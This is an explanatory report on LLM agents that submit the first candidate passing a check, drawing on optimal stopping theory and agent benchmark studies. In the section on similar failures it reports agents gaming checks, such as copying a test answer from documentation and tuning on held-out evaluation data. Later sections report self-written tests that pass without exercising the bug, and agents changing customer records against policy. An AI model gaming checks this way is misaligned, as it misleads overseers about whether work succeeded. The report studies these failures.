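# Premature Commitment in LLM Agents: Accepting the First Candidate That Passes

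## What premature commitment is, and the terms needed to describe it

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that works on a task through software tools. It can search files, run programs, query databases or browse the web, and it uses the results to choose its next step. Premature commitment is a failure pattern in which an agent produces one answer, finds that it meets the stated requirement and submits it, even though the agent had the resources to look for a better one and reason to expect that looking would be worthwhile. The pattern matters most in tasks where acceptable answers differ in quality, such as programming, design, purchasing and research.

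### How an agent works

Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine, is a typical case. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works. The software sends the model a prompt that contains the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. If the model replies with a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. If the model replies with a message to the user, the loop ends. Hundreds of tool calls may come before that message.

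So the basic loop ends whenever the model replies without a tool call. It has no separate step for comparing the answer with alternatives or testing whether the work is complete. The last message is often a report that the job is finished, but it may also be a question to the user.

The *harness* is the software around the model. It gives the model its tools, runs its actions and controls whether it can stop. Some harnesses include a *stop hook*, a rule that tells the agent to continue when it tries to finish. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* and *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 800 agent runs on scientific research tasks, both treat an agent as the model and harness working together. A finding about when an agent stops therefore applies to that combination, and may not hold for the same model in a different harness.

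The *budget* is the time, tokens, tool calls or money that an agent may use on a task (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which models read and write). Runs in the study by Fei and colleagues ended when the agent committed a final report or the budget ran out. A *self-stop* is an agent's decision to end a run with budget left.

A *candidate* is one complete answer, design, option or patch (a set of changes to a program's code) that an agent could submit. Before submitting a candidate, the agent usually applies one or more *checks*, such as a test suite, a simulator, a score or its own review of the work. The *threshold* is the level a candidate must reach to pass a check. The *first passing candidate* is the earliest one in a run that passes every check the agent applies.

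Grading differs from the check because it happens after submission and often uses *hidden tests*, which the agent cannot see. Anthropic also distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A *false pass* is a candidate that passes the check but does not do what the task requires.

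### A program that runs in 92 milliseconds

Suppose a user asks an agent for a program that finds duplicate customer records in under 100 milliseconds. The agent writes one that compares every record with every other record. It times the program at 92 milliseconds on a sample file and submits it. The agent never tries storing the records in a hash table (a structure that can look up an entry without scanning the whole list), which would have taken 11 milliseconds.

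The search narrowed at three points in this short run. The first was the choice of ideas, where the agent generated only one method, pairwise comparison. A longer run would not necessarily have helped, because the agent might have spent another hour optimizing the comparison loop and brought the time down to 85 milliseconds, still far from 11.

The agent measured 92 milliseconds but checked only whether the time was below 100, which discarded the difference in speed between the two methods. It also timed only one file. Pairwise comparison takes about four times as long when the list doubles in length, so a list twice the size would need roughly 368 milliseconds, against about 22 for the hash table. The check also didn't test whether the program finds the right duplicates, so a version that skipped half the records would run even faster and produce a false pass.

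Finally, the agent decided to stop with budget left, and the harness accepted its closing message. The run ended with 81 milliseconds of *headroom*, the difference between the best score so far and a level known to be reachable on the task. An observer who has timed the hash table can compute that figure, but the agent could not because it had timed only one program.

These points are worth distinguishing because fixing one may not fix the others. A stop hook would have kept this agent working but would not have given it the second idea. A stricter limit, such as 50 milliseconds, would have forced the agent to find a new idea without changing how it decides to stop.

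### Satisficing

In decision theory, *satisficing* means searching until an option is good enough and then taking it. The economist Simon (1978) used the term in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, and contrasted satisficing with the classical model of rational choice, in which the decision maker knows every alternative and can compute the consequences of each. Real managers can do neither, so they form an aspiration about how good an option they should find, then search until they find one that meets it.

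More than twenty years earlier, Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* had worked through the example of a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. One objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 are both acceptable by this standard, yet any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. One of Simon's answers is that the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next arrives, and so never gets to choose between the two. A coding agent is usually in an easier position. If it keeps a copy of the 92-millisecond program, it can return to that candidate after trying others, so searching further risks only its budget.

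A second difference is that Simon's aspiration levels move, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce. A 100-millisecond limit in a task description stays the same however easily the first version meets it, unless the agent sets itself a harder target. Simon also allowed the set of options under consideration to change, broadening when satisfactory options are hard to find and narrowing when they are easy to find. This part of the model fits the example rather well, because an agent that succeeds at the first attempt has met no failure that would push it towards a second method.

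Satisficing is often a good policy. A chess player who finds a forced mate, for example, has no reason to look for another. Whether the policy suits a given task depends on how much effort further search takes and how much the options vary. Optimal stopping theory makes this dependence precise.

Simon took from linear programming, a method for planning under constraints, the distinction between a *feasible* plan, which satisfies all the constraints, and an *optimal* plan, which is the best of the feasible ones. Recent agents can find feasible plans far more often than optimal ones, so meeting the constraints can be weak evidence of a solution's quality. *AlgoWorlds* (2026), a benchmark of optimisation tasks, gave seven models up to 255 calls to its information tools. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.25% on feasibility and 38.61% on exact optimality, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.50% and 38.19%. *AlgoWorlds*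 reports that the agents generally gathered enough information to determine the optimum but failed to turn it into the best decision, so these scores do not measure early stopping.

### When a stop counts as premature

*Premature commitment* means treating a candidate as final when the agent had the resources to search further or gather more evidence and had reason to expect a better result from doing so. Stopping early is not enough to meet this definition.

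In the duplicate-finder example, whether the agent stopped prematurely depends on the user's needs and the agent's remaining budget. If the user runs the program once a night on a list that never grows, and cares only that it finishes within the limit, then 92 milliseconds is as good as 11 and the agent was right to stop. If the agent had spent its last tool call on the timing run, it could not have continued anyway. But if the list will double by next year, the task description includes this, and the agent has most of its budget left, then stopping at the same moment with the same candidate is premature, because hash tables are a standard remedy for slow pairwise comparison and would take a few minutes to try.

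The word "expect" is important here. If the 11-millisecond method were an obscure algorithm that nobody had reason to try, its later discovery would not make the earlier stop a mistake. A measured gap between a submission and the best known solution is therefore evidence of premature commitment, sometimes strong evidence, but a firm judgment also requires some account of what the agent could have known and what resources the extra search would have taken. The length of the run is not decisive either, because an agent can work for hours on one approach, finally clear the threshold and still stop too soon.

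### Other uses of the term

In this report, "premature commitment" on its own means submitting the first candidate that passes when more searching would have been worthwhile. Researchers also use the term for two other failures, and the measured rate of one failure is weak evidence of how often the others occur.

*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) studies agents that settle early on one interpretation of a question and follow it for the rest of the run. These agents commit to a line of reasoning, and they can do so long before any candidate exists. Mehta and Datta call settling premature only if it comes before the agent has gathered or used evidence that would change its path. They need that restriction because the hidden states they measured (the model's internal activity) indicated whether behaviour had become stable but not whether the answer was correct.

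Two other works use the phrase in nearly the same way. *TopoBench* (2026), a benchmark of hard topological reasoning, applies the label when a model starts a line of reasoning with a provably wrong move and builds on it for several steps. The label can apply even if the model later backtracks. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had 50 rounds to delegate work to one of two peers, one of them better than the other. A standard exploration algorithm mostly chose the better peer while still sampling the other. The LLM agents stopped comparing and settled on one peer within the first few rounds, and in many of the 30 runs it was the worse one.

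In the remaining use of the term, an agent acts before it has the evidence it needs. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to coding agents that edit code or submit a patch before examining the parts of the program relevant to the change. For example, an edit to a function may look right until one reads the code that calls it. The paper connects the problem to the least-commitment principle in classical AI planning, which is to delay a decision until the available constraints require it.

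Their system, ECLoop, lists conditions for each task, such as inspecting a function's callers before editing it, and blocks an edit or submission until the relevant conditions are met. On the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it raised the share solved at the first attempt by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points with the models MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5-mini. The problem Xu and colleagues address partly overlaps with the first-candidate problem, since it includes patches that look ready because one test has passed. But ECLoop requires evidence about the current candidate, so an agent that supplies it can submit its first patch without ever writing an alternative.

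*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) seems closest to this evidence-based use. It examined agents running on gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini in simulated customer service and labelled 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%) as premature commitments. These included 58 of 300 airline episodes (19.3%) but only 2 of 240 retail episodes (0.8%), so the rate can vary widely with the kind of task even when the definition and models stay the same.

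A single run can show all three failures. The agent with the slow program might assume from the start that disk reads cause the delay, rewrite the file-loading function without looking at the code that depends on it, and then submit the first version that runs under the limit.

### Failures that resemble it

Some agents stop early with nothing to submit. Fei and colleagues gave agents research tasks with six stages, from forming a hypothesis to reviewing the final report. In one run, the model qwen3.7-max completed the first stage, ideation, then said it was stopping and was ready for the next instruction. It had used four turns and about 65 seconds, while the average run in the study took 92.3 steps. It had written no code and delivered no result, and it scored zero.

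Fei and colleagues classify this as "premature termination", which they define as giving up at the first sign of friction. The case barely fits that definition, since the agent had met no obstacle. It behaved as though a user were waiting to reply. In another run, the same model started a forecasting job in the background and then asked what to focus on next. Nobody was there to answer, and the harness killed the job. Neither run is a case of premature commitment, because neither had a candidate, although a crude count of short runs would include both.

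Premature commitment also differs from deliberately gaming a check. One agent in the study had to learn from training examples how to solve differential equations. It found the exact solution to one test problem in the task's documentation and submitted that formula without reading the training data. Another, running on glm-5.2, called the evaluation service 128 times and kept the classifier settings that scored best on data it was supposed to leave untouched. That agent searched at length, but for the wrong thing. The 92-millisecond program is an honest solution that meets the limit, but the agent didn't look for a better one.

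Early stopping in model training has little in common with premature commitment beyond a similar name. Engineers often halt a neural network's training once its error on held-out data stops falling, to keep it from fitting noise in the training examples. This happens while the model's weights are still changing, before any agent has a task to work on, and it usually improves the result.

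## When taking the first passing candidate is a sound policy

Taking the first passing candidate is a sound policy when another attempt would probably not improve the result enough to justify the extra time and compute. Optimal stopping theory, the mathematics of when to end a search, gives an exact version of this rule. Economists developed much of the theory to study people looking for jobs or low prices, but the rule applies equally to an agent that can write one program after another.

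### The reservation-value rule

In the standard model, a searcher draws candidates one at a time. Each candidate has a value X, its worth to the user. The values are drawn independently from a distribution F, which the searcher knows. Each draw carries a fixed penalty c, in the same units as value. For an agent, c covers tokens, tool calls and the user's waiting time. When the search ends, the searcher keeps one candidate, and the payoff is that candidate's value minus c times the number of draws.

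Suppose the best candidate so far has value m. Another draw helps only if X comes out above m, and then it adds X − m. Otherwise the searcher keeps the old candidate and has lost only c. Before subtracting the cost, the expected gain from one more draw is

E[(X − m)⁺]

where E is the average over the distribution F, and the plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. This gain shrinks as m rises, because a better candidate is harder to beat and leaves less room for improvement. At one particular level, the *reservation value* z, the gain equals the cost:

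c = E[(X − z)⁺]

The best rule is to stop at the first candidate worth at least z. If m, the value of the best candidate so far, is below z, one more draw brings a net gain on average, so it is too early to stop. If m is above z, one more draw brings a net loss on average. A longer search doesn't help either, because the searcher keeps its best candidate, so m never falls and every later draw also loses on average.

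McMillan and Rothschild (1994) interpret z the same way in *Search*. Someone holding a candidate worth z does equally well by keeping it or by searching exactly one more time. Thomas Ferguson derives the equation differently in *Applications. Markov Models*. Let V be the average net payoff from searching optimally. A searcher who rejects a candidate is back at the start and can expect V, so they should accept any candidate worth at least V. This gives V = E[max(X, V)] − c, which rearranges to the equation for z. The reservation value z therefore equals V, the average net payoff of the whole search.

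The agent has to compare the cost of another attempt with its expected gain, which is the chance of success times the value of the improvement. Suppose the agent with the 92-millisecond duplicate finder estimates that a hash table has a 50% chance of working, a working version would be worth $20 more to the user, and the attempt would cost $0.50. The expected gain is $10, so the agent should try it. For the user whose list never grows, the gain is zero and the agent should submit what it has.

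### A worked example

Let values be spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The chance that the next candidate beats z is 1 − z, and when it does, the average margin is half of 1 − z. The expected gain is therefore (1 − z)²/2. Setting this equal to c gives

z = 1 − √(2c)

for costs up to 0.5.

Now suppose the task states a threshold of 0.6 and the agent submits the first candidate that reaches it. Four in ten candidates pass, so the agent needs 2.5 draws on average, and the candidates it accepts have a mean value of 0.8. If each draw subtracts 0.005 from the payoff, the average net payoff is 0.8 − 0.0125, or about 0.79. At that rate z is 0.9, and an agent that holds out for 0.9 needs ten draws on average. Those draws subtract 0.05, but the candidates it accepts have a mean value of 0.95, so its net payoff averages 0.90.

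If each draw instead subtracts 0.08 from the payoff, z is 0.6 and taking the first passing candidate is the best policy. On average, an agent that held out for 0.9 would lose 0.80 to draws and obtain a candidate worth 0.95, for a net payoff of only 0.15.

| Cost per draw | Reservation value z | Average draws under the best rule | Average value accepted | Net payoff | Net payoff from stopping at 0.6 |
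|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.18 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The formula also gives the cost per attempt that would justify a given threshold. If candidate values are uniform between 0 and 1, stopping at a threshold t is optimal only if each attempt costs (1 − t)²/2. An agent that stops at 0.6 is therefore acting as if each further attempt cost 0.08, or 8% of the range from worst to best. If the true cost is 0.005, the agent is acting as if attempts cost 16 times as much as they do.

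Accepting the first passing candidate is right when the threshold reflects how much time and compute further search would take, but there is often no reason to expect that it does. A user may have taken a 100-millisecond limit from a contract or from the speed of the old program, without knowing how little effort an agent needs to try again, in which case the limit is only the minimum acceptable performance.

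### Minimum requirements and objectives

The example assumes that the user prefers 0.9 to 0.6, which isn't always true. If a website rejects photos larger than 2 megabytes, a 1.9-megabyte file uploads just as well as a 1-megabyte file, and probably looks better. Value is then a step function of file size, full under the limit and zero over it. Once a candidate has passed, the expected gain from another is zero, so the agent should stop, however little effort further search would take.

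*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) covers this case as part of a more general model. When several approaches might solve a problem and every success is worth the same, the best policy is to try the approaches in order of probability of success per dollar, highest first, and stop at the first success. Many bug fixes roughly fit this description, since one correct fix is often about as good as another, provided that the check can tell whether a fix is correct.

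A user who asks for the fastest possible program has given an objective, and the agent should search until a candidate reaches z. Many requests combine the two, with a minimum that a candidate must meet and a preference for better results above it. In general, the agent should then stop at z or at the minimum, whichever is higher. In the uniform example, suppose candidates below 0.6 are worthless and the rest keep their value. The minimum makes no difference at any cost up to 0.08, because the searcher would have rejected everything below 0.6 anyway. It matters only at higher costs. At 0.18, for example, a searcher with no minimum would accept anything of at least 0.4, but with the minimum it has to continue until a candidate reaches 0.6.

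A request often leaves unclear whether the user would accept any result that meets the requirement or wants the best one possible. "Under 100 milliseconds" could mean either, while "as fast as you can, and under 100 milliseconds" means the user wants the fastest result. An agent may be able to tell from context, or it can ask.

### Methods with different prospects

So far every draw has come from the same distribution. But an agent can usually either adjust its current method or try a new one, and the two have different prospects. Weitzman's model gives each option its own reservation value, calculated with the same kind of equation. The searcher tries the option with the highest reservation value first and stops when its best result so far exceeds the reservation value of every remaining option.

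In his example, a research department can develop two technologies, alpha and omega, but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. With interest at 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the department should develop omega first, because that order has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. Omega's reservation value is about 58 and alpha's is about 56.

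Omega will probably fail, but a failure does little harm when alpha is still available afterwards, and a success ends the search with a large gain. An option's reservation value depends only on the upper part of its distribution, because the searcher will not use a bad outcome, however bad it is. So trying a new method with a much better best possible result can be a better next step than tuning the current one further, even if the new method will probably fail.

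This reasoning depends on being able to make a second attempt. If the department could afford only one project, it should choose alpha. Weitzman also assumes that the outcomes are independent, and notes that the best strategy can become very complicated if they aren't. An agent's attempts often share code and assumptions, so the result of one may change what the agent should expect from the next.

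### Unknown distributions

An agent rarely knows the distribution of candidate values in advance. Rothschild (1974), in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, called the assumption of a known distribution "very poor" even for ordinary shoppers. He analysed a shopper who knows which prices are possible but not how common each one is, and revises an estimate of how common they are after every quotation. The range of acceptable prices generally widens as the search continues, because a shopper who keeps finding high prices becomes discouraged. After some finite number of quotations, the shopper has either bought the item or will accept any price.

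If this pattern carries over to agents, they should be most demanding at the start. An agent's own search gives it less reason to accept the first candidate than any later one, because a single result doesn't show how much candidates vary. General knowledge can provide that information, as it could have for the agent that never tried a hash table.

A good result can also give an agent reason to continue if it changes what the agent expects from other methods. Suppose the agent suspects that reading the file takes nearly all of the program's running time, so every method will take about 90 milliseconds. A first result of 92 fits that theory, so there is probably little to gain from trying another method. A first result of 60 refutes it, and an even faster method may exist. The agent could then reasonably stop at 92 but continue at 60, which no fixed reservation value would allow. Rothschild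 notes that the reservation-value rule can fail when the distribution is unknown, though it still holds under one standard family of prior beliefs. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, found that reservation values remain optimal for a large class of learning rules. In many cases, then, the agent can keep the rule and revise the reservation value as results come in.

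### Saved candidates and deadlines

With a known distribution and a constant cost, being able to return to earlier candidates doesn't change the best rule, because a searcher that rejected a candidate for falling below z has no reason to accept it later. Being able to return becomes valuable when attempts can run out.

*Optimal Stopping*, a set of lecture slides, covers a searcher who has a deadline and must accept or refuse each candidate immediately. Values are again uniform between 0 and 1, and draws are free. With one draw left, continuing is worth 1/2 on average. With two left it is worth 5/8, and with three left 89/128, or about 0.70. The searcher should accept any candidate worth more than continuing, so its standard falls as the deadline approaches. An agent booking travel may face this situation, since a fare it turns down may be gone a minute later.

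A coding agent that saves its drafts is better off. Weitzman's rule holds for a limited number of identical options, so the agent can keep its standard at z until its attempts run out, then submit its best draft. In the uniform example with a cost of 0.005 per attempt and a maximum of ten attempts, about 35% of searches end without reaching 0.9. The best draft in those searches still averages about 0.82, slightly above the 0.80 average for an agent that stops at 0.6. A deadline justifies taking the first passing candidate if there is no time for another attempt, but it is a weak reason when there is time for several.

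### The case for satisficing

Stopping short of z often loses little. In the uniform example, the expected gain from another draw is 0.125 when the best candidate so far is worth 0.5, but only 0.005 when it is worth 0.9. Halving the distance to the maximum value cuts the expected gain by three quarters.

*Cognitive Models of Optimal Sequential Search with Recall* (Bhatia, He and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of people facing almost exactly this problem. Participants could open up to 35 boxes, each containing between 100 and 999 gems, and keep the contents of one. They knew the distribution, and paid between 1 and 50 gems per box depending on the trial. The rule that maximises average earnings is to open about 22 boxes when a box costs 1 gem and about 3 when it costs 50. Across all costs, participants following this rule would have opened 10.3 boxes and earned 863 gems on average.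 They actually averaged 3.9 boxes and 783 gems in one study, and 3.4 boxes and 773 gems in the other. In both studies they got roughly 90% of what the rule would have earned them, with less than 40% of the searching.

How well this carries over depends on how the candidates' values are distributed. No box could hold more than 999 gems, so stopping early could never mean missing an exceptionally large find. Stopping early can sacrifice much more value when a few candidates are far better than the rest, as with Weitzman's omega.

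People who seem to stop searching too early may also be responding to factors that the model of optimal search leaves out. Participants stopped too early in 53% of trials in one study and 60% in the other, and searched too long in only 3% and 2%. Bhatia and colleagues found that this behaviour was consistent with optimal search once the model allowed for mental effort, dislike of risk and occasional errors. This defence is reasonable, although almost any low threshold looks rational if one assumes that searching takes enough unmeasured effort. The defence is easier to test for agents, because an operator can measure the tokens and time that another attempt takes.

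Another argument for satisficing is that working out the best rule takes effort too. Weitzman warned that solving his problem by brute force would be "a combinatoric task of unwieldy proportions" unless there were very few options. His own rule avoids that calculation, but the searcher must still know what it takes to examine each option and how likely each possible result is. An agent in an unfamiliar codebase knows neither. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviewed more than 60 years of research and found that satisficing usually does worse than optimising when the probabilities are known, but can be highly effective under uncertainty.

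Objectives are also uncertain. A score usually measures only part of what the user wants. Making a program faster can make it harder to read, for example, and a user might prefer a clear version that runs in 60 milliseconds to an obscure one that runs in 11. If the score is noisy, the highest of fifty results is probably partly due to luck. In these cases, a long search for the top score can use up the budget without giving the user anything better.

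These arguments support stopping once a candidate reaches a sensible level, which may not be the level in the task description. *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) found that most people in a choice experiment stopped at the first option that reached a satisfactory level, but that this level changed systematically with the conditions of the search. An agent that keeps the level given in its prompt, whether another attempt costs a cent or a hundred dollars, uses a cruder policy than those people did.

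## What a passed check shows about a candidate

The stopping rules above assume that each candidate's value is known. Usually the only information available is that a candidate has passed a check, and some candidates that pass are wrong. How much to trust a pass depends on the check's error rates and on how often the agent produces correct candidates.

### From a pass to a probability

Let p be the base rate, the share of the agent's candidates that are correct. Let a be the check's true-pass rate, the share of correct candidates that pass, and let b be its false-pass rate, the share of wrong candidates that pass. A candidate is correct and passes with probability pa. It is wrong and passes anyway with probability (1 − p)b. The probability that a passing candidate is correct is therefore

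pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a check passes 95% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. If half of an agent's 1,000 candidates are correct, 475 correct ones and 100 wrong ones pass, so a passing candidate is correct about 83% of the time. On a harder task, where only one candidate in ten is correct, the same check with the same error rates passes 95 correct ones and 180 wrong ones, so a passing candidate is correct only about 35% of the time.

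*Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same result in odds, the probability of being correct divided by the probability of being wrong. A pass multiplies the odds by a/b, which is 4.75 here. Lowering b usually helps more than raising a. If the check passed every correct candidate, the multiplier would rise only to 5, while halving b to 0.1 would double it to 9.5.

The agent can also use the odds to decide whether to submit anything. If a wrong result does C times as much harm as a correct one does good, submitting is better than submitting nothing when the odds are above C. In the easier case, the agent should submit unless C is more than 4.75. In the harder case, it should submit nothing if C is more than about 0.53, so the risk of an error can rule out submission even when an error would do less harm than a correct result would do good.

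In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) shows that more attempts raise the chance that some candidate passes but don't make a passing candidate more likely to be correct. He calls this limit the precision ceiling. On the harder task, ten independent attempts produce at least one passing candidate 96% of the time, but that candidate is correct only about 35% of the time.

A pass that comes after many failures deserves even less trust, because the failures suggest that the task is hard. If an agent meets the two kinds of task equally often and can't tell them apart, a candidate that passes on the first attempt is correct 67% of the time, compared with only 44% when the first pass comes on the fifth attempt.

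*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern in short programming problems with models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Problems that took more attempts tended to be harder and to produce more false passes. When false passes were penalized, the best limit on attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free, and for weak models it was sometimes zero.

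### Repairing a candidate against the same check

The formula treats b as fixed, which is reasonable if the agent writes each candidate without seeing the check's results. Many agents instead read the error message and edit the same candidate until the error disappears. This can raise b, because the agent is editing to pass the check. An agent that knows which input failed can fix that one case without fixing the underlying fault.

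*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django, whose admin pages displayed JSON data in Python notation, with single quotes instead of double. A model wrote a test that tried one simple value. The first patch failed the test, so the model wrote a second one that converted the data to JSON and displayed the placeholder for an empty field if the conversion failed. The second patch passed the model's test but failed the project's own, which also included data that can't be converted to JSON and that the page should still display in Python notation.

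The study used 449 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, one system wrote a patch and another system, running on the same model, wrote a test based on the bug report. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated tests, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the project's hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 176 patches passed the generated tests and 58 of those (33.0%) failed the hidden tests.

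Ahmed and colleagues then took the 220 tasks on which Claude's patch had failed the generated test and gave the model up to 15 rounds to revise the patch or the test. This produced 22 more passes, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. Of the other eight patches, one had already been correct before the revision, and revision broke two other correct patches, so the net gain was five correct patches. The overall share of false passes rose to 25.5%, and with GPT-4o it rose to 35.9%.

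Repair alone doesn't explain the jump from 21.8% to 14 out of 22. The model had already failed once on these tasks, so they were probably harder, and a lower p also produces more false passes. Hiding the test's code from the model did not solve the problem, since 13 of the 18 patches that then passed still failed the hidden tests.

*Self-Regression-Test* (2026), a study of agents that repair their own reusable skills, found a milder decline. Skills that needed no repair passed 96.4% of the visible checks and 91.0% of the hidden ones. After three rounds of repair, the figures were 92.8% and 85.4%, so the gap grew by only two percentage points. Repairing a candidate against a check can therefore be worthwhile, but a pass that took several rounds is weaker evidence than an immediate one.

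### Tests that agents write for themselves

Newer models still produce many false passes. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), 90.2% of Claude Opus 4.7's security patches passed a check based on a known exploit, but 32.7% of those failed the developer's test. The exploit check was written in advance, but agents often write their own checks, which can be much weaker.

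*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, build 73 software features in stages. The agents ended 73.8% of the stages with a passing test of their own. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

With these figures, the formula gives about 0.77 for a and about 0.70 for b. A pass multiplied the odds by only 1.1, so it was almost no evidence. This estimate covers only the last test in each stage, so it leaves out the benefit of earlier tests, which the agents had often used to find and fix bugs.

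The base rate of correct code mattered far more than the self-test result. A stage that ended on a passing self-test was correct 71.3% of the time if the previous stage had passed its hidden tests, and 24.5% of the time if the previous stage had failed them. Nobody told the agents about these failures, and they noticed only about one in twenty, so they kept building on broken code while their own tests passed.

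One reason a passed check can be weak evidence is that many tests don't exercise the fault. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes a bug in how a program formats dates for different countries. An agent edits the code and then tests whether the output is a piece of text, which it already was before the edit. The test can show that the edit hasn't broken something else, but not that the bug is gone.

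Xu and Wu recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran in 643 attempts to fix bugs, then reran them on the original, buggy code. Of the passing checks that they could compare, 46.0% also passed on the buggy code, and a few of those failed on the developer's fix. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a patch with no better evidence than passing checks of this kind.

In another version of the experiment, the harness notified the agent whenever a passing check would also have passed on the buggy code. The share of runs with only uninformative evidence fell to 13.6%, but the share of bugs fixed rose only from 65.9% to 66.8%. Better evidence leads to more fixes only if the agent uses it to find a better patch.

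A test can also run the right code but miss the error. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol implement the Zstd compression format. Part of the format uses four streams of data. Agents tested it with four identical streams, so the test would still pass if the program mixed them up.

An agent may also write the same misunderstanding into both its code and its tests. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and the code passed them but failed the hidden tests. In 34, the specification explicitly stated the behaviour the agent got wrong. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) summarises earlier research in which tests written from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% otherwise. For the same reason, a second check adds much less if it has the same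 errors as the first.

### What happens if the agent keeps working

Even if about a third of passing candidates are wrong, continuing helps only if the agent then fixes the mistake. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, tested this on about 6,000 recorded runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified. They replayed each run, applied the hidden tests to its intermediate patches, and calculated what the agent would have submitted had it stopped earlier.

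They also examined what the first passing self-test had covered in 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B:

| What the agent tested | Share of runs | Patches that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| The file or module that holds the hidden tests | 52% | 72% |
| Other tests in the project | 21% | 60% |
| Only a script of its own | 5% | 60% |
| Could not be classified | 22% | 70% |

A pass was more trustworthy when the agent ran the most relevant test file, but 28% of the patches that passed it were still wrong. The agent's copy of the file didn't include the hidden tests, which the graders add later.

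The agent rarely stopped at its first pass. In mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, it then ran another 18 commands on average, mostly more tests and cleanup. In 80% to 87% of these runs, it ended up submitting the patch it already had. When Yang and colleagues asked the model at its first pass whether it would submit, its answer was yes in only 6% to 7% of cases, although most of the patches it went on checking were already correct.

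Further work after a passed self-test seldom fixed a wrong patch. In mini-SWE-agent, 25% to 34% of the runs that passed a self-test had a patch that failed the hidden tests at that point, but only 2% to 6% passed with a wrong patch and later reached a correct one. In most runs with a false pass, stopping there would have lost nothing, because the agent's final patch was also wrong.

Yang and colleagues propose submitting a patch once it has passed the agent's tests twice without changing in between. In 386 new runs, this rule cut inference costs by 22.8% and lowered the share of bugs fixed by 1.0 percentage point, though they could not rule out a drop of more than 2 points. Stopping at the first pass saved more, 24% to 31% on the sets of runs they studied, but lowered the share of bugs fixed by up to 3.9 points. When they trained the model to follow the two-pass rule by itself, costs fell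 by 30% and the share of bugs fixed fell by 1.2 points.

The harness made a large difference. In SWE-agent, which has more elaborate editing tools and a review step before submission, the same model changed its patch after the first pass in nearly half of the runs. Those changes fixed 24 failing patches and broke only 3 passing ones. Stopping at the first pass would have lost 5.4 points, and the two-pass rule would have lost 2.8.

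The effect also depends on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke more patches than it repaired after its first passed check, so stopping it there raised the share of bugs fixed by 1.7 percentage points. Yang and colleagues explain these differences by treating the loss from a stopping rule as the share of runs it stops, times the share of those in which the agent would have changed its patch, times the average gain from a change.

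These results are a serious objection to the idea that agents should always continue after a pass. But they don't show that further search is useless, because most of the extra work went into rechecking one patch. A stop hook that produces only more rechecking would have the same weakness. The study also used open models with extended reasoning turned off where possible, so stronger models may use the extra time better.

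### When the check is another model

When no test exists, an operator may ask another model to read the agent's transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* compared such judgments with a benchmark's scoring of simulated customer service episodes. The judge, gpt-4.1-mini, passed 1,136 of the 1,153 episodes that the benchmark scored as successes and 929 of the 1,007 that it scored as failures.

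If the benchmark's scores are correct, a is 0.99 and b is 0.92. Successes made up 53% of all episodes and 55% of the episodes the judge passed. When the judge read an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so repeating a check like this mostly repeats its errors.

The study uses "premature commitment" for cases where the agent changed a customer's records against company policy, for example by cancelling a reservation it should have left in place. These cases are a useful test of whether a judge can spot a bad result. Human annotators confirmed 11 of them in a sample, and the gpt-4.1-mini judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy document.

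GPT-5.6 Sol did better as a judge but still passed 6 of the 11. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also rejected 40 of 55 episodes that the annotators considered fully correct. A rule that uses no model also caught all 11, by comparing whether the task called for a change to the records with whether the agent had made one. Someone has to specify in advance which requests call for a change, and the rule can't be used to check whether a permitted change was the right one.

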